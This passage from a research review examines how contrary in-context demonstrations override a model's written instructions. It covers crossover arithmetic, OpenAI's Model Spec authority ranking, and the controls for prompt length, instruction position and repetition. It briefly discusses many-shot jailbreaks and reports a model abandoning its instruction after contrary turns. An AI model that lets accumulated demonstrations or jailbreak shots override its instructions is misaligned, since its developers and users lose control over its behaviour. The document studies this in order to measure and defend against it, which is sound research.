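| Favours the instructed reply (d = 3) | 7 | 7 | 49 | 2,401 |
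| Favours neither (d = 0) | 4 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| Favours the demonstrated reply (d = −3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Enough contrary evidence eventually overrides an instruction, as it does a trained default. The equation also predicts that agreement with training has a disproportionate effect on the crossover. With α = 0.5, the same instruction lasts for one turn when the default opposes it and for 49 when the default supports it. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved roughly this way on fixed phrases, with a crossover at one or two turns when the default opposed the instruction and at 31 or more when the default supported it. These results don't test the equation, because many other values would fit two such imprecise figures.

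The same arithmetic might explain why Llama 3.3 70B never crossed over. With α = 0.5 and no default either way, doubling i from 4 to 8 moves the crossover from 16 turns to 64, longer than any conversation in the study. Compared with a model that crosses over at 16 turns, Llama could equally be giving the instruction about twice as much weight or each contrary turn about half as much, since only the ratio of i to g matters.

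Comparing prompts with and without the instruction would test whether its effect is a fixed addition. If it is, the instruction should lower the log odds of the demonstrated reply by the same amount at every number of turns. Camassa and Shiller's data can't be used for this test because they recorded which answer the model gave, but not its probability.

Other results are mixed on whether an instruction adds a fixed amount to the effect of demonstrations. A fixed addition would explain why an instruction to behave well delayed the change in Wolf and colleagues' experiment by only about one sentence. It doesn't explain the redefinition study, in which a sentence that used "mouse" normally made that word more likely after one redefinition and less likely after the other. A fixed addition would have shifted the word's probability in the same direction both times.

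Some instructions probably lower g by making each demonstration count for less. The clearest example is explaining that the replies are hardcoded, which gives the model a reason to discount all of them. The written warning that held off many-shot jailbreaks at every length Anil and colleagues tried may work the same way. With α = 0.5, halving g makes the crossover point come four times as late, and reducing g to zero removes it. A developer who wants an instruction to keep working throughout a long conversation might do better to tell the model how to treat contrary examples than to state the instruction more forcefully, though no experiment described here has compared the two.

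### What OpenAI's rules say about earlier replies

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks who may instruct them. The October version (OpenAI, 2025) puts OpenAI's fixed rules first, then its system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and default guidelines. Earlier assistant messages come last, under "No Authority", together with tool outputs and quoted text. An instruction no longer applies if a later message at the same level contradicts it, but an assistant message can't cancel an instruction this way because it ranks lower. OpenAI also instructs the model not to let its own previous messages affect how it interprets higher-level principles, and acknowledges that developers can insert assistant messages the model never wrote.

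By these rules, a model in Camassa and Shiller's trials should obey the user after 50 contrary turns just as it does after one. GPT-5.2 is the only OpenAI model among the 13. The October 2025 text is a fair standard for it because the next revision, in December 2025, added principles for teenage users and otherwise made only minor edits, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 fell far short of the standard, especially on fixed phrases. With reasoning, it came much closer but still clearly fell short. OpenAI says in the October text that its models do not yet fully reflect it.

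Models also follow instructions from higher levels less often in realistic prompts. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested conflicting written instructions in scenarios where a model uses tools. When the developer's instruction came first, OpenAI's open gpt-oss models followed it 76% to 85% of the time if the prompt contained little else, and 46% to 70% of the time if realistic text surrounded it.

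A ranking of authority doesn't settle every case, because demonstrations can also show what someone wants. A developer who writes sample replies into a prompt usually means the model to imitate them, even though assistant messages have no authority. The 2025 document partly allows for this by letting context alone override its lowest-ranking defaults, such as those on style, and by asking the model to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. Hermes took the same idea to an extreme when it concluded that the user must have wanted French. It was wrong about the experiment, but a user who really wanted Russian would probably have complained long before the forty-third French reply.

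OpenAI revised its Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new version has an updated ranking and a subsection called "consider context carefully", on how conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what people want. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The more a model treats the conversation as evidence of what its user wants, the more it needs to distinguish a user who has changed their mind from one who has simply not objected. The user never objects in Camassa and Shiller's trials, so the trials cannot show whether a model can make that distinction.

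## Separating the number of demonstrations from length and position

After 50 contrary turns in Camassa and Shiller's trials, the prompt contains 50 replies that contradict the model's instruction. The prompt is also much longer, the instruction is 50 exchanges back, and in the fixed-phrase trials the same wrong phrase appears 50 times. Any of these changes could make the model less likely to follow the instruction, so a curve of behaviour against the number of demonstrations may partly reflect prompt length, the instruction's position or repetition.

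| What grows with the number of demonstrations | How it could pass for an override | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the prompt | The model handles long prompts differently, whatever they contain | Unrelated text of equal length |
| Distance from the instruction to the final question | The model gives more weight to recent text | The instruction restated at the end |
| Repetition of a format | The model continues repeated words without learning a rule | Demonstrations of the opposite behaviour in the same format |

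### A habit that weakened in any context

The clearest case concerns Tülu 3, an open model that the research institute Ai2 made by post-training Llama 3.1. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced one of the model's odd habits to its training data. Tülu 3 learned to push back against users from about 11,000 training prompts. About 250 of these asked about false claims of invention, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the training answer denied the claim. The model learned to deny true claims in the same format, and replied that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. The habit became weaker when the researchers trained models on fewer of these denials or added examples that accepted true claims.

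They then tested how context affected the habit by putting example exchanges before questions about true inventions and measuring how often the model rejected the truth as the number of added tokens grew. Some exchanges were denials from the training data, some were helpful answers that accepted a true claim, and others were random, from similar or different domains.

Every kind of example brought the rejection rate well below its level without examples, and the rate tended to fall as the context grew. If only the content of the examples mattered, denials should have raised the rate and random exchanges should have left it unchanged. Murray and colleagues report that denials pushed the rate up and acceptances pushed it down, but the drop from having any context at all was larger. The rate was lower after ten denials than after a single acceptance. Someone who compared only zero and ten denials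 would conclude that demonstrating this behaviour makes it less likely.

Their explanation is that Tülu 3 learned to deny on short questions with nothing before them, so any earlier text makes the prompt less like the ones it learned from. They didn't test this directly, but another of their results shows that such a habit can depend closely on a prompt's wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" all 20 times when they asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never when they asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?".

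The denials were imperfect demonstrations of the habit because they came from training data that rejected false claims, so a model could have learned from them to reject only false claims. But that can't explain why random exchanges also lowered the rate. The added text also came as earlier turns of a conversation, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of tokens from the effect of having earlier turns at all. A habit that came largely from 250 examples in one format is also probably more fragile than refusal, which developers train on many kinds of request.

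### What length does to a default

A longer context can strengthen a model's default behaviour as well as weaken it. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found that models increasingly declined to answer questions with a false premise as the context grew. Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000, and Claude Sonnet 5's reached 78.8% at 512,000. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that random padding alone could raise or lower the refusal rates of AI agents.

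A jailbreak with hundreds of demonstrations can easily reach such lengths. If length makes a model refuse more, the demonstrations must overcome a stronger tendency to refuse than the experimenter measured with a short prompt, so the raw curve underestimates their effect. Length might also help explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more often as examples of reckless advice accumulated.

Unrelated text of equal length can control for the length that demonstrations add to a prompt, but the choice of text matters. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) added 4,096 tokens to multiple-choice exam questions given to Qwen2.5-1.5B.

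| Added to the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| The same kind of text, masked so that the model can't read it | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

Blank space lowered the score by 23 points, while ordinary text lowered it by less than two. An experimenter who used blank space as the control would blame length for a much larger loss than readable text causes. The paper suggests that masked text is a poor control because it leaves long gaps of a kind that doesn't occur in training.

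Ordinary text used as filler can differ from the demonstrations in topic and format as well as in what it teaches. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) therefore used three kinds of filler with mathematics problems: other problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, and unrelated prose. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) lengthened a prompt either by repeating one good demonstration or by adding demonstrations for unrelated problems. It needed these controls because replacing random demonstrations with ones retrieved from training problems had cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5% in some settings. The retrieved demonstrations were much longer, so the number of demonstrations did not reliably indicate the length of the prompt.

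Leaving out the control can reverse a conclusion. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) examined the idea that demonstrations harm performance by distorting a model's internal representations. After allowing for the shift in representations that random text of equal length produced, it found that models with a larger remaining shift tended to benefit more from the demonstrations (correlation 0.65). If distortion caused the harm, the correlation should be negative.

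### Good examples that lowered a model's scores

An older experiment shows that adding examples can hurt performance, and that the harm has little to do with their number. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, gave Mistral 7B Instruct well-written answers to ordinary questions, along with a short set of rules for an assistant. The model already behaved this way by default. The table gives its average scores out of 10 on MT-Bench.

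| Added to the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.55 |
| Rules only | 7.48 |
| Rules and 1 example | 7.18 |
| Rules and 2 examples | 7.27 |
| Rules and 3 examples | 7.21 |
| The 3 examples with their answers moved to the wrong questions | 6.04 |

One, two and three examples lowered these scores by about the same amount, given standard deviations of up to 0.19, so nearly all the decline came with the first example. This doesn't support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that more examples lead to larger declines. In a separate test with dozens of examples, the scores fell only slightly.

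The last row tests content better than unrelated text would, because moving the answers keeps every word in the prompt and changes only which question each answer follows. Since the length stays the same, the further loss of 1.17 points must come from the mismatch. By contrast, Min and colleagues found that random labels barely mattered for classification.

The same three examples helped the base version of the model. Its score on the first turn of each conversation rose from 6.52 to 6.99, while the Instruct version's fell from 7.92 to 7.58. The base model could still learn from examples of a helpful assistant, but for the Instruct version the examples added little new information while still changing the prompt.

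### Where the instruction and the demonstrations stand

Adding demonstrations to a conversation moves its opening instruction further from the end. *Position, Role or Label?* measured the effect of order by giving 14 open models pairs of contradictory written instructions, testing most of the models both with and without reasoning. One experiment placed each instruction inside realistic text, such as a user's request or a page of saved notes, and tried both orders. Excluding pairs that involved the developer's own instruction, models followed the later instruction more than half the time in 25 of 26 model settings.

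A preference for recent text could therefore explain some of the disobedience in Camassa and Shiller's trials, where the contrary replies always followed the instruction. Harmful examples likewise had the most influence in Dai and Patel's experiment when they came last. The effect may differ in size for demonstrations, though, because the later text in *Position, Role or Label?* was another instruction.

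Placing the bare instructions in realistic surroundings clearly made models follow the later line more often in ten settings and less often in six, so the preference for later text did not simply grow with length. The division into messages mattered more. When two conflicting lines shared one message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, compared with 23% to 63% when each line had its own message. If demonstrations have similar effects, overriding an instruction might take more examples when they are pasted below it in the same message than when they are laid out as earlier turns.

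Restating the instruction at the end tests how much its position matters. In *Position, Role or Label?*, moving the developer's instruction from first to last raised its share of wins by 20 to 48 percentage points in Qwen 3 models and by 12 to 20 points in gpt-oss. Even then, it won a majority in only three of the ten Qwen 3 settings, so distance was not the only reason it lost. Moving an instruction is a slightly cleaner test than restating it, because restating also repeats the instruction. Comparing the restated version with a prompt that gives the instruction twice at the start would control for the repetition.

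The position of the demonstrations can affect a model's answers even when no instruction opposes them. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved the same five demonstrations between the start and end of the system prompt and the start and end of the user's message. This changed up to 45.5% of a small Qwen model's answers when it sorted news articles. Early placement usually worked best, but the best position varied with the model and the task. A crossover point measured with one layout may therefore not hold for another.

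### Repeated words

Demonstrations repeat certain words, and repetition makes words more likely even when there is nothing to learn. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, repeated the sentence "Answer is A" to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They then repeated sequences of random words in which only two tokens stayed the same. Repetition still raised the probability of the second token given the first, from about zero to 0.4 when the two were adjacent and to 0.2 when other words separated them.

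They also masked the questions and answer options in demonstrations from a multiple-choice exam, leaving little more than the option letters and the cue "Answer:". The largest LLaMA model was still just as likely to reply with one of the letters A to D. Replacing the letters and the cue with equivalents made such replies much less likely. The model had learned what an answer should look like from the repeated format rather than from the content of the questions.

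The NLL of a demonstrated reply could therefore fall smoothly as demonstrations are added because the model is copying words. Demonstrations of the opposite behaviour help rule out an effect of the shared format, because they have the same layout and number of turns. They don't rule out copying when each behaviour is a single fixed phrase, since the model could copy either phrase. Ruling out copying requires demonstrations that show one behaviour in varied words. Such demonstrations made several models more obedient in Camassa and Shiller's trials.

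Real conversations don't allow such controls, but statistics can partly replace them. *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures chatbot behaviours linked to users' delusions, fits a statistical model with two variables: how much earlier conversation there is, and how often the chatbot has already shown the behaviour in it. This works only if the two vary separately. In a standard many-shot test, every added turn shows the behaviour, so the two rise together and no regression can separate their effects. Dai and Patel avoided this problem by changing the share of harmful examples while holding their total number fixed.

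### Applying the controls to one curve

This invented example shows how the controls change the way an override curve should be read. A model has a written instruction, and each contrary turn adds 100 tokens. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model shows the contrary behaviour.

| Turns added | Contrary turns | Unrelated text of equal length | Turns that obey the instruction | Contrary turns, instruction restated at the end |
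|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| 10 | 28 | 22 | 18 | 22 |
| 30 | 41 | 27 | 16 | 31 |
| 100 | 60 | 35 | 15 | 42 |

A hundred contrary turns raise the rate from 20% to 60%, an increase of 40 percentage points. Unrelated text of equal length raises it by 15 points, so the demonstrations account for the other 25, or five eighths of the change. Correcting for length also moves the crossover point. The raw curve passes 50% somewhere between 30 and 100 turns, but without the 15 points for length it would reach only 45% at 100 turns.

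This subtraction assumes that 10,000 tokens add the same 15 points whether they contain contrary replies or unrelated text. Bigelow and colleagues' equation instead adds effects in log odds. On that scale, the unrelated text multiplies the odds of the contrary behaviour by about 2.2, and replacing it with contrary turns multiplies them by a further 2.8. Applying the factor of 2.8 to the starting rate of 20% gives 41%. The demonstrations would therefore add 21 points on their own and length would add 15, while the remaining 4 points of the increase would appear only when the two act together.

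Comparing contrary demonstrations with obedient ones gives a larger figure. After 100 turns, with length and layout held equal, the rate is 45 points higher with contrary turns than with obedient ones. This gap combines two effects. Compared with unrelated text, contrary turns raise the rate by 25 points and obedient turns lower it by 20.

Restating the instruction lowers the rate by 18 points after 100 contrary turns but by only 4 when there are none, so most of its benefit comes from countering the effect of the turns between the instruction and the question. Subtracting both these 18 points and the 15 for length would be a mistake, because unrelated text also moves the instruction further from the question. Restating the instruction after the unrelated text would show how much the two effects overlap.

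To test whether the effects add, an experimenter can put 10,000 tokens of unrelated text before the 100 contrary turns and compare the result with that from 20,000 tokens of unrelated text alone. If the effects add, the gap should again be 25 points. A much smaller gap would mean that the demonstrations lose influence in longer prompts, and a much larger gap would mean that length makes the model easier to override.
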